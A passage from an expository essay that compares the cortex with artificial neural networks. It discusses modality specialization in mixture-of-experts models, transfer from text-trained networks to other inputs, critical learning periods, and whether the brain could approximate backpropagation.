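Tong and colleagues also found that other data help a network understand images. They trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures. They trained others on only 20 billion, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text, and all of these answered better. Adding text also improved image generation in their experiments, which conflicts with Khandelwal and colleagues' results. Tong and colleagues used a pretrained encoder and separate losses, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues turned pictures into a fixed vocabulary of tokens and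 predicted them one at a time, like words. Either difference might explain the conflict.

Showing that pictures improve a network's use of language is harder, because captioned images also add text. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by training pairs of networks on the same text and captions in the same order. One network in each pair received the pictures, and the other received blank padding of the same length. At equal amounts of computation, their losses on plain text never differed by more than about 0.13%. The network trained with pictures still did better on some spatial problems posed entirely in words, most consistently those about locating objects, finding a route and planning moves. Its advantage in geometry and everyday physics was less consistent.

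This is good evidence that the network uses some of the same weights for both modalities, since knowledge gained from pictures affected its answers about text. The benefit is narrow, however, and joint training requires more computation. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* estimates that a network needs 4.7% more total computation to reach the same text loss if it trains on one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more if it trains on three for every ten.

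Sharing weights does not guarantee transfer between modalities. In *MJEPA* (2026), an encoder that processed both sound and video benefited from having both only when its training included a loss for predicting each from the other. Without that loss, training did not directly push the encoder to represent a bark and a picture of a dog similarly.

### Whether experts divide the work by modality

In mixture-of-experts networks, the experts are usually feed-forward layers of identical design, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) distinguishes this learned routing from fixed rules that send images to one set of experts and text to another. With learned routing, engineers can check whether experts come to specialize by modality when no rule assigns them to one.

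In Tong and colleagues' network, experts specialized by modality. Each layer had 256 experts and used 16 for each token. The group classed an expert as a text expert if text tokens were over three times as likely as image tokens to go to it, and as a vision expert if the reverse was true. Most experts became text experts, especially in the early layers, while later layers had more vision experts and more that handled both. The experts used most when the network described pictures were also those used most when it generated them. The division was only partly spontaneous, because the designers had reserved one expert per layer for text and one for images. The image tokens also came from a separate encoder, which probably made them easy for the router to distinguish from text tokens.

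Khandelwal and colleagues looked for the same division and found almost none. In their largest network, the difference between text and images was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two modalities use the experts in identical proportions. Two other reports also conflict. *MoEMB* (2026) describes a network in which the choice of experts depended much more on the type of input than on the task. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of around a trillion parameters in which experts specialized mainly by task. According to the report, the model learned text, images, video and audio together from scratch and matched or outperformed specialized models.

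| Network | Experts used per token | Division by modality |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 16 of 256 | Strong, with more mixed experts in later layers |
| *MoEMB* | 8 of 256 | Strong in early layers, then fading until the final layer |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 2 of 16, plus one that is always active | Almost none |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Under 3% of parameters active | Weaker than division by task |

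The number of experts may explain part of this. With only 16, a router has less room to reserve some for one modality. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest load balancing as another cause. Engineers add this correction to keep the router from overusing a few experts and neglecting the rest. Load balancing can't be the whole explanation, because Tong and colleagues also used it and still found specialists. Whatever the cause, a uniform design does not always produce separate areas for separate senses.

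### Removing the specialized experts

A router's choices, like a brain scan, show which parts are active but not whether a task depends on them. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for such dependence in three widely used vision-language models by removing experts, much as the ferret experimenters had destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

In each model, the group found experts that received an above-average share of image tokens, at least ten times their share of text tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had 727 of these vision-exclusive experts out of 6,144, and together they handled a quarter of the image routing. The group removed them all and let the router send their tokens to the next-best experts. It also removed the same number of experts at random and, in a separate test, silenced every expert for image tokens only or for text tokens only.

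| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive experts removed | less than 1 lost | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Random experts removed | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| All experts silenced for image tokens | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| All experts silenced for text tokens | −45 | −37 | −37 |

Removing the vision-exclusive experts did no more harm than removing random ones. The vision-exclusive experts were active, receiving the most detailed parts of each picture and producing outputs of normal size, but other experts could do the same work. The models depended much more on experts that processed the question and the answer. Reading text in pictures was the only ability that required experts at the image tokens in all three models. These results do not mean that the models could see without any visual processing, because attention still worked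 throughout and all three models receive images that an encoder has already processed.

Load balancing created many of the vision-exclusive experts in Kimi-VL. The model has a learned correction that spreads tokens across experts, and when Ge and colleagues removed it, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53 with no change in the model's behaviour. *MoEMB* reports that specialization emerged without load balancing while an existing model was adapted, but that model may already have had specialists.

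Ge and colleagues also tried to imitate sensory deprivation. They continued training a model on text alone to see whether text would take over the unused vision experts, as language activates the visual cortex of people born blind. It did so only when load balancing forced the router to use them, and the takeover neither improved the model's performance on text nor harmed its performance on images. Because the model had already been trained on images, it is closer to an adult who loses their sight than to someone born blind. A better test would withhold images from the start of training.

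### A network with brain-like clusters

Experts have no location, whereas cortical areas have fixed neighbours and nearby neurons usually respond to similar things. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, added a spatial layout to an existing model that handles text, images, video and sound. They gave each unit a position on a two-dimensional sheet and called the result Topo-Omni. They then fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained it a little further, on about 4,500 videos with the loss

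L = L_task + αL_spatial.

The first term kept the model's answers close to those of the original. The second, a spatial smoothness objective, penalized the model when nearby units responded differently. This penalty stands in for the space and energy that long connections use in a brain.

Clusters of units formed that preferred faces, objects, scenes or written words. The face and object clusters responded to ten kinds of picture much as the corresponding areas of the human brain do, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. The correlations for scenes and words were about 0.6 and not statistically significant. Other clusters responded to speech, voices, sentences or arithmetic. The model also developed smooth maps of the visual field and of sound frequency, but not the clear pinwheels that appeared even in the rewired ferrets. When the group suppressed the 10% of vision units most selective for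 faces, the model could hardly identify faces but still recognized bodies, scenes and objects fairly well. These units had no adequate substitutes, unlike the vision-exclusive experts that Ge and colleagues removed.

This is better evidence about how cortex might be laid out than about why areas specialize. When the same model was fine-tuned without the smoothness objective, its units' responses resembled the human ones about as closely. Most of the selectivity therefore came from ordinary training, and the smoothness objective mainly grouped similar units together. This fits Cannell's suggestion that each function has a preferred place in the brain because connections use resources.

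Topo-Omni also cannot show how a uniform sheet divides into visual and auditory regions, because the original model already had separate encoders for vision and sound. The designers placed these side by side, with the language module above them. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that early development, built-in connections and the statistics of the input probably shape the cortex too, and that their model does not show how much each contributes.

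### Learned specialization and innate modules

Tong and colleagues' experts began with the same design and random weights, yet many came to specialize in text or images. This weakens the inference, sometimes made, that adults have innate modules because they have separate brain areas for faces, speech and so on. If uniform parts can specialize through learning, then specialization in an adult brain is roughly what we would expect with or without innate modules, and it does little to show which view is right.

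Other evidence for innate structure, such as the fetal boundary between V1 and V2, is unaffected. Defenders of uniformity still have to rely on the largely innate wiring that delivers each kind of input to explain why areas appear in nearly the same places in everyone. Tong and colleagues supplied something comparable when they gave their network image tokens from a separate encoder. A few innate differences in wiring could therefore be enough to start a division of labour that learning then completes.

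The benefit of separate feed-forward layers might seem to be evidence against modality-agnostic networks, because the engineers, like evolution, decided in advance which weights would serve which modality. *MoST* (2026) similarly assigned some experts to speech and others to text, and the model performed well on both. In an ordinary mixture of experts used for comparison, speech and text tokens spread across all the experts.

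Tong and colleagues' network gave each modality separate layers, but these layers had the same design, started from random weights and learned by the same method. Their success suggests that it helps to give each modality its own weights. V1 and A1 do not share synapses either, so a network that uses exactly the same weights for sight and hearing is less like the cortex than one that gives each modality its own layers of a common design. An advantage for separate layers is therefore compatible with both cortical uniformity and learning from scratch.

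Engineers do not always get better results by fixing the division themselves. When Tong and colleagues replaced the two fixed layers with a mixture of experts, perplexity fell from 15.06 to 12.49, though much of the improvement may come from the mixture's size of about 13.5 billion parameters. In a fairer comparison between mixtures with 256 experts, reserving one expert for text and another for images lowered perplexity only slightly, to 14.785 from 14.794 with a single reserved expert for both. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey of such designs, cites work by Mustafa Shukor and colleagues in which learned specialization outperformed fixed routing by modality.

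Evidence against uniformity would have to show that different modalities need different mechanisms. The differences found so far are fairly modest. Tong and colleagues let image patches, but not text tokens, attend to one another in both directions. They also found that splitting experts into smaller units stopped helping vision sooner than language. In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, audio gained more from extra parameters than from extra data. Byrnes would call these different settings of one method. Marcus could reply that the cortex may need larger differences for working memory or planning, which experiments on text, images and sound were not designed to detect.

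## Moving a trained network to a new kind of input

The newborn ferrets resemble a network trained from scratch on different data, because their auditory cortex had no earlier learning to carry over. Sending signals from the eye to a mature auditory cortex, which has adapted to sound for years, would be more like giving images to a network trained on text, which is the moved-weights grade of modality-agnosticism.

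When surgeons joined the fingers of adult owl monkeys, the animals' brains were already mature, but their input changed only within the sense of touch. With artificial neural networks, researchers can switch a trained network to an entirely different kind of input and control how much of the network can still learn.

| Network | Closest situation in a brain |
|---|---|
| Random weights, all trained | Newborn cortex that learns from scratch, with rerouted input |
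| Trained on text, then all retrained | Mature cortex that can still change throughout |
| Trained on text, then mostly frozen | Mature cortex with fixed internal connections, where only the routes in and out can adapt |
| Random weights, mostly frozen | No natural equivalent, but useful as a control |

### A frozen language model on images and proteins

In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They trained new input and output layers, and adjusted the position embeddings and the parameters that rescale activations between layers. Less than 0.1% of the weights could change. Tokens could exchange information only through attention that GPT-2 had learned from text.

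The group tested the network on seven tasks. In two of them, it had to recall or combine strings of bits. In ListOps, it had to compute the result of nested operations, such as the maximum of a list that contains the minimum of another list. MNIST uses handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 uses small photographs in ten categories. A harder version, CIFAR-10 LRA, converts each photograph to greyscale and supplies it one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The last task was to predict a protein's fold from its amino acid sequence.

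| Task | Frozen, trained on text | Frozen, random weights | Fully trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling bits | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
| Combining bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 38% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 38.6% | 36.1% | 42% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen language model performed about as well as a fully trained model on all seven tasks. They suggested that attention learned from text might be suited to "efficient universal computation". If so, a network that had learned one modality well would already have most of what it needed for the others, and a mature brain area might need little more than new input and output connections.

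"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" also tests a simpler explanation, that text training helps only because it leaves the weights at a convenient size. A random network was given the same average and spread of weights in each layer as GPT-2. It did better than a network with ordinary random weights on most tasks, but worse on CIFAR-10, where it scored 56.5%.

The comparison with full training was less reliable. Several of the fully trained scores came from other groups' experiments, and the CIFAR-10 score came from a three-layer network because the twelve-layer one was hard to train. When Lu and colleagues unfroze all of GPT-2, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 32.9%, a larger drop than training the extra parameters should normally cause.

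### The learning rate

The damage came from the size of the training steps, which is set by the learning rate. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, pointed out that Lu and colleagues had used the same learning rate, 0.001, for nearly all their tasks. A mostly frozen network can be trained with large steps because few of its weights change. For the unfrozen networks, 0.001 was just below the learning rate at which performance collapsed.

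Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They used a separate set of examples to choose the best rate for each kind of network, then averaged the test accuracy of three runs.

| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
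| All trained, from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All trained, starting from text | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

The ListOps scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because Rothermel and colleagues also corrected the data. The old software had cut off long problems and dropped the closing brackets, which made many problems impossible to solve.

Each pair of rows answers a different question:

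- The two frozen networks differ only in what their fixed layers contain. Text training was worth 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 on the pixel-by-pixel version, so circuits learned from text have some use for images even when they cannot change.
- Comparing the frozen language model with full training from random weights tests Lu and colleagues' main claim. The frozen model lost by 11.5 points on both ListOps and CIFAR-10. Only on MNIST, which is easy, did it come close.
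- The two fully trained networks show whether text provides a better starting point when everything can change. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and added 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 LRA. The small loss on ListOps is within the variation between runs.

Pretraining on text also sped up learning on three of the four tasks. On CIFAR-10 LRA, the retrained language model matched the frozen model's best score in about 53,000 steps, while the network that started from random weights needed about 180,000. That network was faster only on ListOps.

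Rothermel and colleagues left open why pretraining on text helped so much on CIFAR-10 LRA. It may have helped because the task, like language, requires a network to connect tokens that are far apart in a long sequence. The network that started from random weights reached only 74% accuracy on its training images, compared with 91% for the one pretrained on text, so much of the benefit came from fitting the training data better.

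These results refute the claim that circuits trained on one modality and then frozen perform as well on another modality as circuits that can learn from it. They do not refute the weaker claim that earlier training on text can sometimes help a network learn visual tasks. Neither claim is needed to explain the ferret results, because the ferrets' auditory cortex could learn from its new input throughout development.

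### From text to images since 2021

Recent experiments mostly retrain the whole network. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, found that GPT-2 scored 68.8% on ImageNet when it started from its text-trained weights and 66.5% when it started from random ones. Llama 3.2, a newer and larger language model, scored 89.4% and 79.7% on CIFAR-10 with the same two starting points.

Luo and Shen ran these comparisons at one learning rate, 0.001, the same rate that misled Lu and colleagues. Starting from random weights, the larger network did worse on CIFAR-10 than GPT-2, possibly because the rate suited it badly. They did vary the rate for another part of their method, a preliminary round of training on pictures with random labels, which helped at every rate they tried.

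Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Let ViT Speak*, trained a vision encoder to predict captions and found that starting from a language model's weights did not necessarily produce a better encoder. They trained on a billion captioned images, showing the network each one eight times. A network trained on that much data benefits less from starting with pretrained weights.

A stricter test allows no retraining. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) trained small transformers on raw bytes of text, images or audio and used their predictions to compress files. Better predictions produce smaller files. These networks could not beat standard compression programs on a modality missing from their training. Earlier work with much larger language models found better transfer, so size may matter.

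### From text or images to speech

More of what a language model has learned can carry over to speech, because speech contains words. *OmniVoice* (2026) describes a system that reads text aloud. When the system started from a language model's weights, its word error rate on one test was 1.57%, compared with about 2.5% when it started from random weights at either of two learning rates. This comparison answers the objection that defeated the 2021 claim, but knowing a language should obviously help a system read it aloud.

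Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ImageTTS*, retrained the image generator FLUX.2 to produce speech from text. They turned each recording into a spectrogram and trained the network to generate these spectrograms as pictures. After 100,000 updates, its word error rate was 2.7%. The same network trained from random weights had an error rate of 4.2% at that point, and 3.8% after 150,000 updates.

The two networks in that comparison shared one training schedule, which may have suited one better than the other. FLUX.2 could also already follow text, because it had been trained to make pictures from written descriptions. This could explain why the benefit was mainly in getting the words right, while similarity to the speaker's voice barely changed (0.78 against 0.77).

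Starting from a network trained on text can also hurt performance. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Held and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 1.7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, mostly speech with transcripts. The network that started from a language model had an error rate of 17.3% when transcribing speech, compared with 7.0% for the one that started from random weights. The gap grew during training. The network that started from a language model still did better on tests of written knowledge, and the two were about equally good at producing speech.

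The text-trained networks had sudden jumps in their loss, so a different learning rate might have narrowed the gap. In a separate test of translating speech into English speech, networks that started from text-trained weights did no better than those that started from random weights. Networks first trained on audio scored several times higher on the usual measure of translation quality.

Many engineers use text-trained weights for speech. The *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) reports that starting an audio encoder from layers of a language model sped up training and improved the encoder's representation of speech. The speech recognizer in the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) combines a separately trained audio encoder with a decoder taken from a language model. *Slamming* (2025) found that the benefit depends on the language model, with one family of models gaining much more from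 its text training than another.

### What carries over

A trained network might carry over knowledge of the world, or only general ways of processing input, such as tracking which items in a sequence belong together. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by first training vision transformers on data that contained no knowledge of the world. Before training the networks on images, they briefly trained them to fill in missing closing brackets in sequences of brackets. This requires tracking which brackets are open and in what order they were opened.

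The brackets took up 1% of the training budget and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. The group compared several variations on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Preparation before training on images | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.5% |
| Nested brackets | 72.0% |
| Nested brackets, with each sequence shuffled | 67.2% |
| A string followed by an exact copy | 66.4% |
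| Nested brackets, with the learned weights then shuffled within each layer | 69.5% |

The benefit came from the nesting of the brackets, since a network first trained on shuffled brackets did worse than one with no preparation. Most of the benefit was in the last third of the layers, whereas ordinary pretraining on images mainly improves the early layers. Too much training on brackets reduced the benefit.

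These results help explain how text could help vision without containing any pictures. They also fit the idea that a short genetic rule could give a general learner a useful start, since a few lines of code can generate all the bracket sequences. The prepared network still has to train on images before it can recognize anything.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion with language models that later received a vision encoder. They varied the text used to train the language models, then tested the combined systems on questions about pictures. Answers that required reasoning improved as the share of code, mathematics and science in the text increased, up to about three-quarters. The improvement was similar with three different vision encoders. Skills closer to perception, such as reading text in an image, depended more on the encoder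 and on later training with pictures.

As of late 2026, the evidence favours limited transfer. Earlier training on another modality often speeds up learning, and it helps most when the new task involves language or reasoning. It helps much less with perception, and Manakul and colleagues found that it can interfere. If cortex behaved similarly, a mature area given a new input might reuse some of its circuits but would still need to relearn the early processing of the new signal.

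### Critical periods in networks

Animals have critical periods early in life, when abnormal input can do permanent damage. If surgeons remove a child's cataract too late, the child may never see well through that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in artificial networks.

They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, at first with pictures blurred by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. After a varying number of epochs, or passes through the training pictures, they switched to sharp pictures for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst cases it made about three times as many errors as normal. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage when they started about 30 epochs into training and had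 little effect when they came much later.

The kind of deficit mattered too:

- Turning the pictures upside down did no lasting harm. Adult humans also adapt to goggles that invert what they see.
- Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues compare this with animals raised in the dark, whose critical period lasts longer and who suffer less than animals with distorted sight.
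- Adding layers to the network made the damage from blur worse.

To find the cause, the group measured how much the network's predictions depended on its weights. They used a quantity called the Fisher information, whose total over all the weights is

E‖∇ ln p(y|x)‖²,

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y for picture x, ∇ is the rate at which ln p changes with each weight, and E is an average over pictures and the network's own answers. A high value means that small changes in the weights would alter the predictions a lot. It rose steeply early in training and fell once accuracy levelled off, and the network was most sensitive to blur when it was high.

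In a normal network, the middle layers came to matter most. Blur destroyed the details those layers would have used, so the network relied on its last layers instead. If the pictures became sharp early enough, the middle layers recovered. Later, the balance between layers hardly changed.

Other work has extended this to networks that combine two streams of input. According to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), Kleinman and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network's ability to combine data from different sources depends heavily on whether it receives properly correlated inputs early in training. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods even in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. The main causes of these periods were the number of layers and the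 structure of the data.

A toy example shows how layers can make an early disadvantage last. Suppose a network has two inputs, a left eye and a right eye, which both have the value 1 when open. It should output 1. Each input passes through two weights in a row, a and b, so its strength is p = ab. The error is e = 1 − p₁ − p₂. In very small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate be and b at the rate ae. If a and b start out equal, then

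dp/dt = 2pe,

which means that a stronger connection grows faster.

Suppose both strengths start at 0.01 and the right eye stays closed until the left eye's strength reaches 0.5. Once the right eye opens, both strengths grow by the same factor until they add up to 1. Learning then stops because no error remains, with the left at 0.98 and the right at 0.02. If each eye had only one weight, both strengths would grow by the same amount regardless of their size, ending at about 0.75 and 0.25. In the deeper network, a temporary closure leaves the right eye almost useless by itself, much as it did in Hubel and Wiesel's kittens.

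### How far the likeness goes

Neuroscientists usually attribute critical periods in animals to chemical changes that start and end periods of plasticity. Achille and colleagues found a critical period in artificial networks, which have no such chemistry. It appeared even when they kept the learning rate constant, so it does not depend on the common practice of lowering the rate as training goes on. In these networks, the early learning itself makes later change harder.

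The likeness extends to details such as the harmlessness of inverted pictures and the milder effect of having no useful input. But similar effects can have different causes. In an animal's brain, chemical controls could add to a difficulty that any layered learner would face. Achille and colleagues suggest that the brain may prune connections because it has already lost flexibility, rather than the other way around, but they do not claim that their networks are valid models of the brain.

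Critical periods can be reconciled with the finding that text-trained networks can learn to see, since early training can help or harm a network depending on what it teaches. A network trained on blurred pictures learns to ignore fine detail that it later needs, while one trained on text or brackets can learn to track relationships that are also useful in images. The lasting disadvantage in transcribing speech that Manakul and colleagues found may be a case of harm.

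If signals from the eye reached an adult animal's auditory cortex and the animal never learned to use them, it may have failed because the critical periods for plasticity had ended or because the circuits had already specialized for sound. Neither would be evidence against cortical uniformity, since a network with the same learning rule in every layer can also lose the ability to adapt.

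## Differences in learning rule, starting state and training data

Nearly all large artificial networks adjust their weights by backpropagation. Neuroscientists do not know what procedure the cortex uses, how much useful wiring it starts with, or how it learns from so much less text than a language model. If brains and transformers turn out to differ greatly in these respects, they may share little beyond the range of things they can learn.

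### Backpropagation and the weight transport problem

Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, however many layers lie between that weight and the output. In a tiny network, an input x passes through a weight w₁ to a hidden unit with output h = w₁x, and then through w₂ to give y = w₂h. If the right answer is t, the error is e = y − t. With a loss L of ½e²,

∂L/∂w₂ = e · h and ∂L/∂w₁ = e · w₂ · x.

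The adjustment to w₂ depends only on the error and the signal that arrived at that connection, while the adjustment to w₁ also depends on the value of w₂, which belongs to a connection further along.

Backpropagation uses a connection's forward weight, such as w₂, to pass the error back. A computer can look up this weight, but signals cross synapses in only one direction, so a brain would have to return the error along separate fibres whose strengths matched those of the forward ones. Scientists recognized this difficulty, called the weight transport problem, in the 1980s and long took it as evidence that brains cannot use backpropagation, according to the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026). Two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that they are sometimes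 missing and that their strengths do not match precisely. It adds that backpropagation needs a coordinated schedule, while the cortex runs continuously without one.

Exact matching is less important than it first seemed. Suppose the error returns through a fixed random strength b instead of w₂. In very small steps, w₁ changes at the rate −e·b·x and w₂ at the rate −e·w₁·x, so

b · dw₂/dt = w₁ · dw₁/dt.

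It follows that b·w₂ − ½w₁² stays constant. If both weights start near zero, b·w₂ stays close to ½w₁², which cannot be negative. The forward weight w₂ therefore takes the same sign as the feedback weight b, and the error changes w₁ in the right direction, though by the wrong amount.

The Bern group's method matches the strengths of the connections running in each direction between two neurons. If one neuron makes the other fire more often than the reverse, the imbalance shows in their spikes, and each synapse can correct it using information available at that synapse. On image recognition, this worked much better than leaving the strengths mismatched, but ordinary backpropagation was still the most accurate.

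*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of 32 combinations of network design and learning method, finds that the largest successful systems rely on backpropagation or closely related methods. That conclusion would change if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation, with similar computing power, on the full ImageNet dataset or in a GPT-class language model. *Local processors*, a review of computation in dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals), also reports that local rules have yet to match backpropagation on such tasks.

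These results are about engineering. Graphics chips suit backpropagation and run most local rules inefficiently, which has probably slowed the development of alternatives. The cortex may use a powerful local rule that nobody has found. A general learner needs a rule that can train many layers, but that rule need not be backpropagation. If the cortex uses a different one, it is less like a transformer but could still be a general learner. That idea would be in doubt if the cortex's rule could not train deep circuits, because evolution would then have had to supply more of the wiring.

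### Proposals that the cortex does something equivalent

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the cortex approximates backpropagation by comparing its own activity at two moments. For about 100 milliseconds, the network settles on a prediction. Then the outcome arrives, and its effects spread through two-way connections to neurons everywhere. If a neuron becomes more active at this point, it was too quiet before. Each synapse changes by an amount proportional to

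x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻,

where x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, the minus sign marks the prediction and the plus sign the outcome. If the sender stays at 1 while the receiver rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the synapse strengthens in proportion to 0.2. No separate error signal is necessary.

O'Reilly traces the two phases to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Many weak fibres from layer 6 of the cortex produce the prediction there, and a few very strong fibres from layer 5 deliver the outcome in bursts. A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. In *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), a simulated visual system with this circuit, trained only on prediction, learned to group three-dimensional objects by shape.

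In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses a second in each half of a 200-millisecond window, gave the receiving cell matching stimulation, and repeated this ten times.

| Stimulation | Strength of the synapse after 30 to 35 minutes | Prediction if only total activity matters |
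|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 142% of baseline | Same as for high, then low |
| High, then low | 73% | Same as for low, then high |
| Low throughout | 112%, no reliable change | Least strengthening, or weakening |
| High throughout | 109%, no reliable change | Most strengthening |

The last column describes standard Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when both of its neurons are very active. The results contradict it and fit O'Reilly's rule. But the synapses were in the hippocampus, and the experimenters controlled the activity of the neurons on both sides. The experiment shows that synapses can respond to a change in activity over the right interval, but it doesn't show that such changes carry errors from one cortical area to another. O'Reilly, who is one of Jang's co-authors, suggests that a fast enzyme and a slow one compete to produce the effect, but nobody has confirmed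 the difference in speed.

O'Reilly also argues that the cortex must approximate backpropagation because no other method is known to scale to human-level intelligence. Anyone who accepts the claim for this reason cannot count cortical backpropagation as separate evidence that brains resemble transformers, because the resemblance was already part of the argument.

In *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity*, Nejad, Anastasiades and colleagues (2025) propose that predictions are compared with sensory input between layers of the cortex. Sensory signals reach layer 5 directly but take longer to reach layers 2 and 3, because they go through layer 4 first. Layers 2 and 3 can therefore use slightly old input to predict what layer 5 is receiving now. In the University of Oxford's example, layers 2 and 3 predict whether an apple will fall, and the input to layer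 5 shows whether it does.

The group's simulated cortex saw striped patches that turned 18 degrees in either direction or stayed still, depending on a cue. A simple decoder could read the next patch from the upper layers with 93% accuracy. Without the delay, the model failed to predict the next patch. Layer 5 also had to learn to reconstruct its own input, since otherwise the upper layers and layer 5 could have eliminated the error by producing the same constant output. The model reproduced an experimental finding that synapses from the upper layers to layer 5 switch from weakening to strengthening as layer 5 becomes more active.

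The model learned by gradient descent, so it is better evidence about what the layers might compare than about how real synapses get their error signals. However, it still learned when the feedback from layer 5 had random strengths. The theory also depends on layer 4, which is less developed in some areas than in others, so some areas would need another source of delay.

The most direct evidence for precise teaching signals comes from mice. *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, describes how Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues connected eight to ten cortical neurons to a display. To earn sugar, a mouse had to make some of these neurons more active and others less. The experimenters had chosen the connections, so they knew whether each neuron's activity should rise or fall.

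*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, an earlier version of the study, sets out three possibilities. The dendrites might carry no error signal, the same signal in every neuron, or a signal suited to each neuron's role. The two sets of neurons received opposite signals, which supports the third possibility. A reward chemical such as dopamine, broadcast to many cells at once, could not have delivered opposite signals to them. Mice failed to learn when the group suppressed those signals. The experiment does not show how the brain calculated the signals, and backpropagation is only one way to calculate them.

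Ohmae and Ohmae (2025), in *The brain-AI convergence*, rely more on similarities in what brains and networks end up doing. Cortical activity during language resembles activity in GPT models, which are trained to predict the next word, more than activity in older language networks trained in other ways. In their own model of the cerebellum, a three-layer network learned to predict the next word, and its middle layer came to distinguish subjects, verbs and objects without being taught to. They acknowledge that predictive coding, their favoured theory of the cortex, has each layer produce and use its own errors, whereas backpropagation starts from errors at the output. O'Reilly rejects the usual version of predictive coding because it needs separate neurons to signal errors, and he finds little evidence for such neurons.

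Different learning rules can produce similar results. *How visual learning happens in the brain*, also from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, describes networks that learned to recognize objects by gradient descent. In the networks whose behaviour matched that of trained animals, the stage representing the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, changed much as that area did in the animals. The researchers consider the networks useful models even if brains learn differently.

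### Random mixing and one learned layer

Steven Byrnes suggests that parts of the brain may avoid most of the problem. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he describes pattern separation, in which a very large number of cells combine incoming signals at random. A single layer of adjustable synapses then learns which combinations are useful.

Suppose a cell should respond when exactly one of two signals, a and b, is present. No weighted sum of a and b with a single threshold can do this. But if the random layer contains a cell c that fires only when both are present, a + b − 2c gives the right answer. With enough random cells, some will be useful by chance. The learned synapses all feed the same output, so they can share one error signal, which doesn't have to travel back through a second layer.

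Byrnes finds likely mixing layers in the cerebellum, the hippocampus, layer 4 of many cortical areas and the brains of fruit flies. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of the small cells that do the mixing, far too many for the genome to specify each one's connections. Genetically identical flies also differ in how these cells connect. Byrnes concludes that random mixing would imply learning from scratch, because evolution could not prepare the next layer to use it and the output would be useless until the animal learns.

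The evidence for random connections is much better for flies and the cerebellum than for the cortex. One reader of Byrnes's post, who was interested in neuroscience, doubted that connections from layer 4 to the layers above are random, and pointed out that motor cortex lacks the usual layer 4. Random mixing also reduces performance, as Rothermel and colleagues found with mostly frozen random networks. Byrnes himself says an engineer would probably do better to train the extra layer.

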